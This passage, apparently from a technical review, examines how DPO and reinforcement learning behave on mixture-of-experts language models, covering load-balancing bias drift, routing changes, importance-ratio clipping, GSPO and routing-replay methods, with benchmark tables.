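The last column shows how much the implicit reward depends on the reference model. Without the reference model, the score is the log-probability of the answer, which falls with every extra token. The correct chat answers in RM-Bench average 40 tokens in the short version and 351 in the detailed one. At a log-probability of $-0.5$ per token, the totals would be $-20$ and about $-176$, a gap that would far outweigh any difference in correctness. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability cancels most of this gap.

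A good implicit reward doesn't guarantee a good policy, either. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.10, and DPO changes these to 0.02 and 0.05. The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, but the policy still writes the rejected answer more often than the chosen one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that an assumption in DPO's derivation fails when the reference model strongly favours the worse answer, as it does here.

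Comparisons between models trained on different data don't help settle the dispute. In *RMGAP* (2026), the implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B scored 55.4 and an explicit Skywork model of similar size scored 70.0, but the two had different base models and preference data.

The controlled experiments all used dense decoder-only models. Razin and colleagues note that letting the hidden states change during training adds architecture-dependent terms to their equations. Those terms didn't cancel the effect in their experiments, which trained all the weights. This hasn't been tested in MoE models, where a training step can also change which experts process an answer.

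## What does DPO do to a mixture-of-experts model?

DPO can improve an MoE model, but load balancing can make the result worse. The clearest case is Instella-MoE, which has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion of them for each token. Its developers, Liu and colleagues, first ran DPO with load balancing on, as is usual, and the resulting model was less accurate than the SFT checkpoint. After they switched off load balancing, DPO raised the average benchmark score by about a point.

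An older MoE model, OLMoE, improved under DPO even with load balancing on, so the problem doesn't affect every MoE model. The two models balance their experts by different methods, which may well explain the different results.

### How DPO changed the routing in Instella-MoE

Liu and colleagues used preference pairs that the Allen Institute for AI had built for its dense Olmo 3 models. The chosen answer in each pair contains a reasoning trace from Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer contains one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. The contrast is this large because, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), further supervised training on the stronger model's traces made Olmo 3 worse, but the same traces became useful again when paired with much worse ones.

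To see what load balancing did, Liu and colleagues compared two DPO runs that were otherwise identical. In each of the 26 MoE layers, they checked whether tokens still went to the same experts as in the SFT model:

| | Load balancing on | Load balancing off |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens whose top-scoring expert changed | 54% | 5% |
| Overlap of the six selected experts with those of the SFT model | 0.42 | 0.94 |

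The overlap is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the two models share $m$ of their six experts, the overlap is $m/(12-m)$, so four shared experts give 0.5 and three give 0.33. An average of 0.42 means DPO with load balancing replaced about two and a half of the six experts for a typical token in each layer. With load balancing off, the overlap of 0.94 means one expert was replaced for about every fifth token.

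DPO changed Instella-MoE's routing a lot for such a short training run. With load balancing on, about 59% of expert choices stayed the same after DPO. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about 60% of OLMoE's expert choices after the first 1% of pretraining already matched those of the finished model. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but DPO seems to have changed Instella-MoE's routing about as much as the last 99% of pretraining changed OLMoE's.

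Some rerouting may be harmless or even useful. Muennighoff and colleagues found that routing in OLMoE's later layers depends more on the predicted output token than on the input token. If DPO changes which token the model predicts, some routes should change too. Some of the 5% that changed without load balancing could have changed for this reason.

There is much less evidence that DPO affects dense models differently. Liu and colleagues state in one sentence that the same recipe did not lower a dense model's accuracy. They don't name the dense model or give benchmark scores for it or for the failed Instella-MoE run, so readers can see how far the routing drifted but not how much the drift lowered accuracy.

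Instella-MoE is also unusual in that each layer's router uses the token's vector from before that layer's attention step, to save time. This could make routing more or less stable than in a standard MoE model.

### A fixed bias step at a tiny learning rate

Liu and colleagues suspected load balancing because they had set its strength for pretraining and SFT, where learning rates are far higher than in DPO. Instella-MoE balances load mainly by shifting the biases of overused and underused experts a fixed step after each batch.

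In pretraining, that step was 0.001, as in *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a study of small bilingual models. An expert with 1% too many tokens gets the same correction as one with twice its fair share, and the correction doesn't depend on the learning rate.

For DPO, Liu and colleagues used 150,000 preference pairs, three quarters of a pass over the data, and batches of 256 pairs. That makes

$$\frac{150{,}000\times 0.75}{256}\approx 440\ \text{steps},\qquad 440\times 0.001=0.44$$

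so a bias could move by up to 0.44 if every adjustment went the same way. This calculation assumes that the pretraining step size was still in force in the failed run, which Liu and colleagues imply but don't state outright. Router scores in this kind of design lie between 0 and 1, so a shift of 0.44 could easily change which experts the router selects.

The ordinary weights moved far less. The peak learning rate in DPO was $8\times10^{-8}$. With the AdamW optimiser, which Liu and colleagues used in pretraining, a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate at each step. Over 440 steps that comes to about 0.000035, even without the planned decay in the learning rate. The ratio between the two step sizes changed enormously from one stage to the next:

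| Stage | Peak learning rate | Bias step divided by learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | $4\times10^{-4}$ | 2.5 |
| SFT | $1\times10^{-4}$ | 10 |
| DPO | $8\times10^{-8}$ | 12,500 |

A bias and a weight aren't directly comparable, because a router score combines 2,048 inputs, each with its own weight. If every input has a size of about 1 and all 2,048 weights move by the full 0.000035 in whichever direction changes the score most, the raw score changes by about 0.07 and the score after the sigmoid by less than 0.02. Changes in lower layers can add to this by altering the router's input, but the biases could still have moved far more.

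The 0.44 is an upper limit, and a bias would normally stop well short of it, because the adjustments start to go both up and down once an expert's load is close to average. If a coin toss decided the direction of each adjustment, a bias would typically end up about $0.001\times\sqrt{440}\approx0.02$ from where it started. Even that might be enough to change which experts are chosen, since the scores of 64 experts spread evenly between 0 and 1 would be only 0.016 apart.

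Preference training also does little to repair the damage. If worse routing lowers the log-probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer by 30, the DPO margin and loss stay the same, and the gradient contains no signal to undo the change. This would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that DPO converged normally but produced a less accurate model. An SFT loss would have risen, because it depends only on the probability of the example answer.

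Liu and colleagues switched off bias adjustment and the auxiliary loss together, so their experiment can't show which of them caused the drift. Judging by the arithmetic, the biases are the more likely cause, because the auxiliary loss had a coefficient of only 0.0001 and acts through the gradient, where the tiny learning rate also limits its effect.

Someone could test the effect of the biases without computing gradients by running the 440 batches of preference data through the released SFT checkpoint, updating only the biases, and then measuring the model's accuracy. If accuracy fell as it did in the failed run, the biases would be the cause.

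*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another MoE model, whose pretraining schedule holds the bias step at 0.001 during warm-up, then reduces it to zero along a cosine curve. The model's developers believed that a constant step does harm once the routing has largely settled. A model trained this way would enter DPO with its biases fixed, unless someone reset the schedule.

### Instella-MoE and Olmo 3 on the same preference data

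With load balancing off, DPO raised Instella-MoE's average over twelve benchmarks from 71.6 to 72.7. Liu and colleagues also tested the dense Olmo 3 7B before and after its own DPO stage, which used the same family of preference data. Its average rose from 69.3 to 69.8. The Olmo 3 developers had published their own scores for the dense model on the same benchmarks, so three sets of changes can go side by side:

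| Change from SFT to DPO | Instella-MoE, tested by Liu and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B, tested by Liu and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B, tested by its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | +1.9 | +2.2 | +5.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +3.3 | +0.5 | +2.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | +0.4 | −2.7 | −0.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +4.7 | +2.9 | +7.3 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | −4.4 | −4.6 | −2.0 |
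| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | +5.9 | −1.5 | +6.7 |
| Average of all twelve benchmarks | +1.1 | +0.5 | +2.3 |

The last two columns describe the same dense model, but the average gain is 0.5 points in one and 2.3 in the other. They also differ in whether the AlpacaEval 2 score rises or falls. Instella-MoE's average gain of 1.1 is between the two, so these results give no evidence that a well-configured MoE model gains less from DPO than a dense one.

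Instruction following got worse in both models, and by almost the same amount in Liu and colleagues' tests. The larger dense model, Olmo 3 32B, also lost 3.3 points on IFEval. Since the drop appears in both dense and MoE models, the preference data probably caused it. The pairs differ mainly in the quality of reasoning, and a model that reasons better doesn't necessarily follow the exact wording of a request.

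The comparison wasn't controlled, even though both models used the same preference data, because they entered DPO with different pretraining and different strengths. Instella-MoE's SFT mixture contained Olmo 3's SFT data, but Liu and colleagues added hundreds of thousands of maths, science and programming examples. They then trained on a further selection of 512,000 examples aimed at the model's weaknesses.

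Liu and colleagues report no safety benchmark. The Olmo 3 preference data include almost 12,000 prompts from safety datasets, and the dense 7B model's safety score rose from 65.8 to 67.7 during DPO. We don't know whether Instella-MoE's refusals also improved, or whether they got worse in the failed run.

### OLMoE improved with load balancing on

OLMoE balances its experts with an auxiliary loss alone. Muennighoff and colleagues ran SFT and DPO both with and without this loss. They also tried KTO, a method that labels single answers as good or bad instead of comparing two. The table includes a dense model from the same institute, OLMo 7B:

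| Model and training | GSM8K (maths) | BBH | AlpacaEval | XSTest | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, SFT | 40.5 | 38.0 | 69.2 | 84.1 | 54.0 |
| OLMoE, SFT and DPO | 45.5 | 37.0 | 84.0 | 82.6 | 57.7 |
| OLMoE, SFT and KTO | 45.5 | 34.1 | 81.6 | 86.6 | 57.7 |
| OLMoE with load balancing, SFT | 36.5 | 35.7 | 66.9 | 84.8 | 52.8 |
| OLMoE with load balancing, SFT and DPO | 42.5 | 39.3 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 57.1 |
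| Dense OLMo 7B, SFT | 25.0 | 35.7 | 70.9 | 86.1 | 50.0 |
| Dense OLMo 7B, SFT and DPO | 9.0 | 16.6 | 83.5 | 87.5 | 46.0 |

With load balancing on, DPO raised OLMoE's average by 4.3 points, slightly more than the 3.7 points it added without load balancing. Load balancing did lower the scores, but mostly during SFT. This is the opposite of what happened in Instella-MoE, and it fits the idea that bias adjustment caused the problem there. OLMoE's auxiliary loss had a coefficient of 0.01, a hundred times that of Instella-MoE. Its learning rate was also higher, at $5\times10^{-7}$, and the settings listed by Muennighoff and colleagues imply about 5,700 steps of DPO. DPO still improved OLMoE's scores even though the balancing loss had far more opportunity to disrupt the model.

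The two experiments also differ in almost everything else, including the preference data and $\beta$, which was 0.1 for OLMoE and 5.0 for Instella-MoE. Muennighoff and colleagues didn't measure how many individual tokens changed experts during DPO. They found that the overall share of tokens going to each expert stayed about the same after SFT and DPO without load balancing, which eases the worry that some experts would fall out of use. But these shares can stay constant even if many tokens change experts.

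The paper is inconsistent about whether the released model used load balancing during SFT and DPO. The main text says it did not, while an appendix says it did. The released model's scores match those of the run without load balancing, so the main text is probably right.

In the dense OLMo 7B, DPO cut the maths score from 25.0 to 9.0 and the reasoning score from 35.7 to 16.6. (Muennighoff and colleagues print averages of 49.3 and 49.1 for this model, which don't match the individual scores, so the table gives averages calculated from the individual scores.) Since a dense model has no routing, these results show that accuracy can drop after DPO for other reasons. They don't show that dense models are more fragile, because OLMoE had a better training mix and the models differ in pretraining.

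A small change in pretraining can also reverse the effect of DPO on a particular skill. Muennighoff and colleagues repeated SFT and DPO on a version of OLMoE that had the same architecture but skipped the last 100 billion tokens of pretraining, when the learning rate falls to zero. DPO lowered that version's maths score from 43.0 to 36.0, but raised the finished version's score from 40.5 to 45.5.

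DPO and KTO reached the same average score, but DPO lowered the XSTest score by 1.5 points while KTO raised it by 2.5. XSTest checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous. The KTO run also made 1.3 passes over the data instead of three and used a different optimiser, so the loss function may not be the reason for the difference. Muennighoff and colleagues chose the DPO model for release because it did better on AlpacaEval.

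### Should preference training change the router?

Switching off load balancing still leaves the router's own weights free to change. The best evidence on whether to train them comes from supervised fine-tuning. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, adapted three MoE models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma 4 26B-A4B and GPT-OSS-20B, to maths and to classifying users' intentions. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. To measure forgetting, they also tracked two general tests, MMLU-Pro for knowledge and reasoning and IFEval for instruction following:

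| Parts trained | Score on the new task | Change in MMLU-Pro | Change in IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 68.6 | −3.3 | −3.6 |
| Experts and router | 68.1 | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| Experts and attention | 67.0 | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 61.7 | −10.4 | −7.9 |

Training the router as well as the experts changed scores on the new tasks by half a point and slightly reduced forgetting on one of the two general tests. Li and colleagues recommend not training the router unless a task needs different routing. Either choice is defensible on these numbers. Preference training might behave differently because it also pushes the model away from rejected answers.

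Li and colleagues found a clearer effect from load balancing. Without an auxiliary loss, the average score on the new tasks was 68.5. A coefficient of 0.0001, the value in Instella-MoE, lowered it to 68.1, while 0.01, the value in OLMoE, lowered it to 64.6. If preference training works similarly, the auxiliary loss alone was probably too weak to do much damage in Instella-MoE.

Freezing the router's weights would not be enough to keep the routes from changing. Training the layers below changes the router's inputs, and bias adjustment alters the routes without changing the router's weights. A developer who froze the router but left bias adjustment on could still get the drift that Liu and colleagues observed.

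Preference training can damage a router more directly in systems that choose between whole language models. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) describes a router that is itself a language model. For each token, its final linear layer picks one of several expert models, and the router also adjusts that expert's predictions. When the researchers applied DPO to the entire router, the final layer often overfitted to the preference data and became worse at choosing experts. They therefore excluded that layer from the DPO loss and kept training it on SFT examples. Choosing between whole models differs from choosing between small networks inside a layer, but the result is a reason to test DPO with the router frozen.

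Researchers can also target the router with preference training. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), a method called Expert Preference Optimization compares two routes for the same token instead of two answers to the same prompt. The preferred route predicts the text better than the router's current route. Training raises the scores of experts that appear only in the better route and lowers the scores of those that appear only in the worse one. It updates the last layer's router and leaves every expert and every other router frozen. Because the preferences come from prediction error, the method tests whether the model had the right experts but didn't use them, and doesn't teach the model what people prefer.

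### Experts for different preferences

Some researchers build a mixture of experts specifically for preference training, so that different experts can learn different tastes. Ordinary DPO fits one policy to all the pairs, even when some raters wanted a cheerful answer and others an informative one. Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, replace the single policy with a weighted average of several:

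$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{k}w_k(x)\,\pi_k(y\mid x)$$

Each expert $\pi_k$ assigns its own probability to the answer and has a KL penalty towards its own reference model. The weights $w_k$ add up to one. Mix-DPO uses the same weights for every prompt, while in MoE-DPO a small gating network sets them for each prompt.

Preference pairs come without expert labels, so training alternates between two steps. The first estimates each expert's responsibility for a pair from the expert's weight and the probability it assigns to the observed preference. If two equally weighted experts assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to that preference, their responsibilities are $0.8/(0.8+0.4)\approx0.67$ and 0.33. The second trains each expert on the pair in proportion to its responsibility.

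Bohne and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small dense model, writing film reviews. The pairs rewarded positive sentiment, informativeness or correct grammar. One version had three output layers ("heads") on a shared GPT-2, and another had three complete copies of the model:

| Model | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Mix-DPO, three heads | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
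| Mix-DPO, best head for sentiment used alone | 0.720 | 0.394 | 0.213 |
| Mix-DPO, three copies | 0.664 | 0.350 | 0.465 |

Both mixtures beat ordinary DPO on sentiment and grammar but did worse on informativeness. A single head beat the three-head mixture on two of the three measures, which counts against a method meant to gain from combining experts. Bohne and colleagues see clear specialisation, but the heads' average responsibility for their own kind of data ended at about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, barely different from the one third expected with no specialisation.

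MoE-DPO had higher sentiment scores than ordinary DPO in a test with both film and book reviews. With a gating network that kept learning during training, it scored 0.639 for films and 0.734 for books, compared with 0.603 and 0.648 for ordinary DPO. With a frozen gating network, it scored 0.709 for books. MoE-DPO's extra heads add parameters, so some of the gain could come from the larger model.

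*PMoL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adds small LoRA modules to a frozen language model as experts. It assigns a group of experts to each of three preferences: helpfulness, harmlessness and empathy. A router weights all the experts for each token. The router can also give weight to an "empty" expert, which adds nothing, so the output depends more on the original model.

The DPO loss alone doesn't keep the groups separate, so PMoL adds a loss that pulls the router towards a target. For a harmlessness pair, the target divides 80% of the weight evenly among the experts in the harmlessness group, so each expert in a group of four would have a target of 0.2. The remaining 20% can go elsewhere, which lets the groups share what their preferences have in common.

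Liu, Xu and colleagues compared this with other balancing losses, scoring the answers with a separate reward model for each preference:

| Loss added to DPO | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Empathy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.481 | 0.638 | 2.843 | 1.654 |
| Even use of all experts | 1.453 | 0.691 | 2.757 | 1.634 |
| Balancing loss from Switch Transformers | 1.391 | 0.716 | 2.553 | 1.553 |
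| Groups, 80% target | 1.447 | 0.962 | 2.735 | 1.714 |
| Groups, 100% target | 1.129 | 0.946 | 2.384 | 1.486 |

Both ordinary balancing losses gave a lower average score than no balancing. The grouped loss with the 80% target greatly improved harmlessness and slightly reduced helpfulness and empathy. Full DPO without added experts scored slightly higher on harmlessness, at 0.982, but only 0.875 on helpfulness. A single ordinary LoRA module scored higher on helpfulness, at 1.474, but only 0.615 on harmlessness.

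These methods avoid the conditions that caused trouble in Instella-MoE. Neither uses top-K selection, so a small change in the router's scores can't cause a sudden switch between experts. In PMoL, the original model stays frozen, and the added modules' average output is about a thousandth the size of the modified layer's output, so a poor choice of experts there has little effect. In a pretrained MoE model, by contrast, the routed experts perform much of each layer's computation, and no one has assigned a preference to any of them.

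## Why is reinforcement learning less stable on mixture-of-experts models?

Reinforcement learning (RL) on an MoE model sometimes collapses. Accuracy rises for a few dozen steps, then drops sharply and often never recovers. The leading explanation is that changes in routing distort the importance ratio, which RL algorithms use to correct for training on answers from a slightly different version of the policy. Standard DPO has no importance ratio, so this problem is separate from the load-balancing failure in Instella-MoE.

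Controlling the routing has prevented collapse in several experiments, which is good evidence that routing contributes to it. But none of these experiments included a matched dense model, and nearly all used rewards for correct answers to maths or coding problems rather than for answers that people prefer.

### The importance ratio and clipping

Each round of RL begins with a *rollout*, in which the policy generates a large batch of answers. Developers often split the batch into mini-batches and update the weights after each one. From the second mini-batch on, the policy is learning from answers that an older version of it wrote. The importance ratio corrects for this. For token $y_t$ it is

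$$w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy at the time of the rollout. If a token has become twice as likely since then, its ratio is 2 and it counts double.

Tokens with extreme ratios could dominate an update, so PPO clips the ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Each token contributes

$$\min\big(w_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_t\big)$$

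to the objective. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the answer did than expected. Because of the minimum, clipping works on one side only. A token from a good answer stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token from a bad answer does so once its ratio falls below 0.8, since the policy has already moved far enough in the right direction. Ratios on the other side go unclipped. A token from a bad answer with a ratio of 5 gets five times the usual push.

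GRPO uses the same ratio and clipping. To estimate the advantage, it samples a group of answers to each prompt, standardises their rewards within the group and assigns each answer's standardised reward to all of its tokens. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the correct ones have an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58.

### How routing changes the ratio

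Most large RL systems generate answers with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. Even with identical weights, the two give slightly different probabilities, because they round numbers differently and add them in a different order. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, include this difference in the ratio. With $\mu$ for the inference engine's probabilities and $\pi$ for the training engine's, the full ratio for a token is

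$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{difference between engines}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{updates since the rollout}}$$

leaving out the prompt and earlier tokens for brevity. The second factor is the $w_t$ of PPO and GRPO.

In a dense model, small rounding errors and small updates usually keep both factors close to 1. In an MoE model, each probability also depends on which experts the router selects, and changes in that selection can affect both factors. When two experts have nearly equal router scores, rounding can make the engines choose different experts even with the same weights, just as a tiny update changed the selection in the earlier example with two experts.

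A mixture-of-experts model often routes the same tokens to different experts when it is run in a different engine or after its weights are updated. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems in the inference engine, then ran the resulting 20 million or so tokens through the training engine. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a single update to the base version of the same model changed roughly 10% of the experts used for the same answer.

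An update probably changes routing much more than switching engines does. Although both figures are 10%, the one for engines counts routing decisions rather than individual experts. The model uses eight experts per token in each layer. If a changed routing decision usually replaces only one of them, the two engines disagree on little more than 1% of the experts.

These jumps undermine an approximation that token-level algorithms rely on. The reward belongs to the whole answer, so the exact correction is the product of all the token ratios, which varies too wildly to be useful. Zheng, Lin and colleagues show that correcting each token separately is a first-order approximation to it. If each ratio is $1+\delta_t$, then

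$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t$$

as long as every $\delta_t$ is small. For two tokens with ratios of 1.01, the product is 1.0201 and the approximation gives 1.02. For ratios of 0.286 and 1.5, the product is 0.429 and the approximation gives 0.786.

The only direct comparison with a dense model is of the mismatch between the two engines' probabilities. Ma and colleagues estimated the KL divergence at 0.0015 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model, and 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, which is dense. Tokens whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model. The two models also differ in size, though, and the mismatch varies among MoE models. The divergence was 0.0041 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite but only 0.0004 for Moonlight-16B-A3B, which is lower than the dense model's.

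### GSPO's ratio for the whole answer

Suppose one token in a 200-token answer falls in probability from 0.7 to 0.2, as in the earlier example, while every other token keeps its probability. The token's ratio is 0.286, far outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2. GRPO leaves the token out of the update if the answer was bad, and gives it only 29% of its normal weight if the answer was good. In both cases, the cause is a change of experts that may have nothing to do with what the policy has learned about this token.

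Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the token ratios with one ratio per answer:

1. Sample a group of answers to each prompt and standardise their rewards, as in GRPO.
2. For an answer of $T$ tokens, compute the geometric mean of the token ratios, $s=\big(\prod_t w_t\big)^{1/T}$.
3. Clip $s$, so that an answer stays in the update or drops out as a whole.
4. Give every token in a remaining answer the same weight, $s\,A$.

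In the example, $s=0.286^{1/200}\approx0.994$. This is well outside GSPO's clipping range, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues set to between 0.9997 and 1.0004, much narrower than GRPO's. GSPO therefore drops all 200 tokens if the answer was bad, where GRPO would have dropped one, and keeps them all at nearly full weight if the answer was good. Averaging shrinks the jump's effect more in longer answers. If no other token's probability changed, the same jump would fall within the range in an answer of more than about 4,200 tokens.

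Zheng, Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and GSPO on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch, and tested it on maths and programming. GRPO converged normally only when they forced the model to reuse earlier routes. GSPO trained stably without this and reached higher scores with the same amount of computation, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The researchers describe the routing problem as specific to MoE models but report no run on a dense model.

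The proposed explanation is that the probability of a whole answer stays fairly stable even when the probabilities of individual tokens jump. But the clipping may matter more than the weighting. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B that kept GSPO's clipping but removed $s$ as a weight. The learning curves mostly overlapped with those of full GSPO. This is plausible because multiplying by $s$ changes almost nothing when $s$ is very close to 1.

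### Replaying the routes

*Routing replay* removes the changes in routing instead of averaging over their effects. In the version that Ma and colleagues introduced, Rollout Routing Replay (R3), training works like this:

1. During the rollout, record which experts the inference engine selects for each token in each layer.
2. In the training engine, use those experts instead of the router's current choice.
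3. Compute their weights from the current router scores, $g_i=e^{s_i}/\sum_{j}e^{s_j}$, where the sum covers only the recorded experts.
4. Compute the loss and gradients as usual.

The router can still learn, because the gradient flows through the weights $g_i$. An older version, which Zheng, Lin and colleagues call R2, records the routes when the training engine recomputes the old probabilities. Both R2 and R3 keep updates from changing the route, but only R3 also corrects differences between the engines.

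In Qwen3-30B-A3B, R3 halved the KL divergence between the engines, bringing it close to the dense model's, and made tokens with a large mismatch about ten times rarer. Ma and colleagues then trained the model on maths problems, for up to 180 steps. They also tested *truncated importance sampling* (TIS), which leaves the routes alone and weights each token by the ratio between the training and inference probabilities, capped at 2. The scores below are the best averages over four maths tests that each run reached:

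| Starting model | Updates per batch | Method | Best score | Collapse at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General SFT | 8 | GRPO | 48.8 | 120 |
| General SFT | 8 | GSPO | 66.8 | none |
| General SFT | 8 | GRPO with R3 | 68.1 | none |
| General SFT | 8 | GSPO with R3 | 69.0 | none |
| General SFT | 1 | GRPO | 62.2 | 60 |
| General SFT | 1 | GRPO with TIS | 66.2 | 105 |
| General SFT | 1 | GRPO with R3 | 71.8 | none |
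| Pretrained only | 1 | GRPO | 61.7 | 105 |
| Pretrained only | 1 | GRPO with TIS | 69.2 | none |
| Pretrained only | 1 | GRPO with R3 | 70.7 | none |
| Pretrained only | 1 | GRPO, router frozen | 62.5 | 120 |
| Reasoning SFT | 4 | GSPO | 74.6 | 90 |
| Reasoning SFT | 4 | GRPO with R3 | 77.0 | none |

With one update per batch, the weights don't change between the rollout and the training pass, so the difference between the inference and training engines must have been enough to cause the collapse. GSPO worked about as well as R3 on the general SFT model, but training collapsed when it was used on the reasoning model. Freezing the router didn't prevent collapse either, because the router's input still changes.

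R3 also helped outside maths and on another model. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained to fix software bugs over many turns of tool use, it scored 38.6 on SWE-bench Verified with R3 and 31.8 without it. Training without R3 collapsed after about 90 steps. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, R3 raised the best maths average from 23.6 to 26.4 and again prevented a collapse.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues got a different result with one update per batch. They trained a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with a simple policy-gradient algorithm. When the algorithm corrected for the difference between the engines' probabilities, training was stable and adding R3 did not help. Without that correction, training collapsed quickly even with R3. They suggest that Ma and colleagues' runs may have been too short to show the problem. Their own test was also harsher, because the inference engine used 8-bit numbers and the training engine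 used 16-bit ones.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues found that training with more updates per batch needed both clipping and replay. R2 did better than R3 with two updates per batch, but it couldn't keep training stable with four or eight, where R3 did better.

The proposed explanation is that replay biases training. It trains the model as if it would always follow the recorded routes, but the deployed model chooses its own experts. R2 avoids this bias in the first mini-batch, because the router would still choose the recorded routes. R3 has the bias from the start, which may be worth accepting only when the policy changes a lot between rollouts.

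The recorded routes also become outdated as the router learns. *PR2* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a small predictor to each router that learns how the router's choices shift over the next few updates. The model follows the predicted routes during the rollout and replays them during training. On the AIME 2024 maths competition, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base scored 40.3% with this method, 28.0% with ordinary routing replay and 30.9% with GSPO.

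Replay is harder when a system updates the weights while an answer is half written. The inference engine usually reprocesses the first half with the new weights, which can change its routes. The second half is then generated using these new routes, although the first half's tokens were generated using the old ones, so one training pass can't match both. Ma and colleagues describe workarounds, such as training on the two halves separately, but these require extra computation.

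### Giving less weight to changed routes

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, let the router choose freely but reduce the weight of tokens whose router scores have changed. For each token, their method takes the $K$ experts that the old policy selected in each of the $L$ MoE layers and compares their old and new scores:

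$$\gamma_t=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\log r^{\mathrm{new}}_{\ell,k}-\log r^{\mathrm{old}}_{\ell,k}\big|\Big)$$

The value of $\gamma_t$ is 1 if every score is unchanged and 0.5 if every score has halved. The method sets a minimum for $\gamma_t$, multiplies it by the token's clipped ratio and takes the geometric mean over the answer. It treats $\gamma_t$ as a constant when computing gradients. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues let gradients flow through $\gamma_t$ in a small model, training collapsed after about 40 steps.

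The formula can miss the kind of change that causes a sudden jump. In the earlier example, expert 1 loses its place when its score falls from 0.501 to 0.499. That gives a $\gamma_t$ of 0.996, although the token's probability has dropped by more than two thirds. The geometric mean also spreads the effect over the whole answer, so one token with a $\gamma_t$ of 0.5 lowers the weight of a 200-token answer by only about 0.3%.

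On five maths tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 77.1 with this method, 76.4 with GSPO and 71.5 with GRPO. The GRPO score was below the model's starting score of 74.2. The lead over GSPO is small, and a related method called GMPO also scored 76.4. Scores on AMC23, one of the five tests, are all multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with a 40-problem test, so one problem could change the average by half a point. The study did not include a dense model for comparison.

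Zhang, Wu and colleagues also tried replaying the old experts and freezing the router, but neither stabilised training satisfactorily. They tested both in a 385-million-parameter model that uses one expert per layer. When only one expert is chosen, R3's formula gives it a weight of 1 whatever its score, so the router would get no gradient from the loss. If they used this formula, that might explain why replay helped less than in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

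### Router Drift Control

Router Drift Control discards the answers with the largest changes in routing. Jin and colleagues developed it because replay withholds gradients from experts that the current router would choose but the rollout did not use. The method has four steps:

1. For each answer and layer, calculate what share of the expert selections went to each expert, once for the rollout and once for the training engine.
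2. Take half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, and average this over the layers. The result is a drift score between 0 and 1.
3. Among answers of similar length, discard the 8% with the highest scores.
4. Train on the remaining answers with the router's own current choices.

If the four experts' shares of tokens in one layer change from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, the layer contributes 0.1 to the score. The score can understate drift because it only uses each expert's total. If one token moves from expert 1 to expert 2 and another moves the opposite way, the shares stay the same.

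Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths problems and tested it on maths competitions and logic puzzles. They combined the method with TIS in every run. The last row for each test shows *asynchronous* training, in which the model kept generating answers during training, so some answers came from older versions of the policy.

| Test | Training | GRPO | With R3 | With TIS | With TIS and drift control |
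|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 update per batch | 65.2 | 65.4 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 4 updates | 50.8 | 57.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 16 updates | 40.0 | 48.7 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
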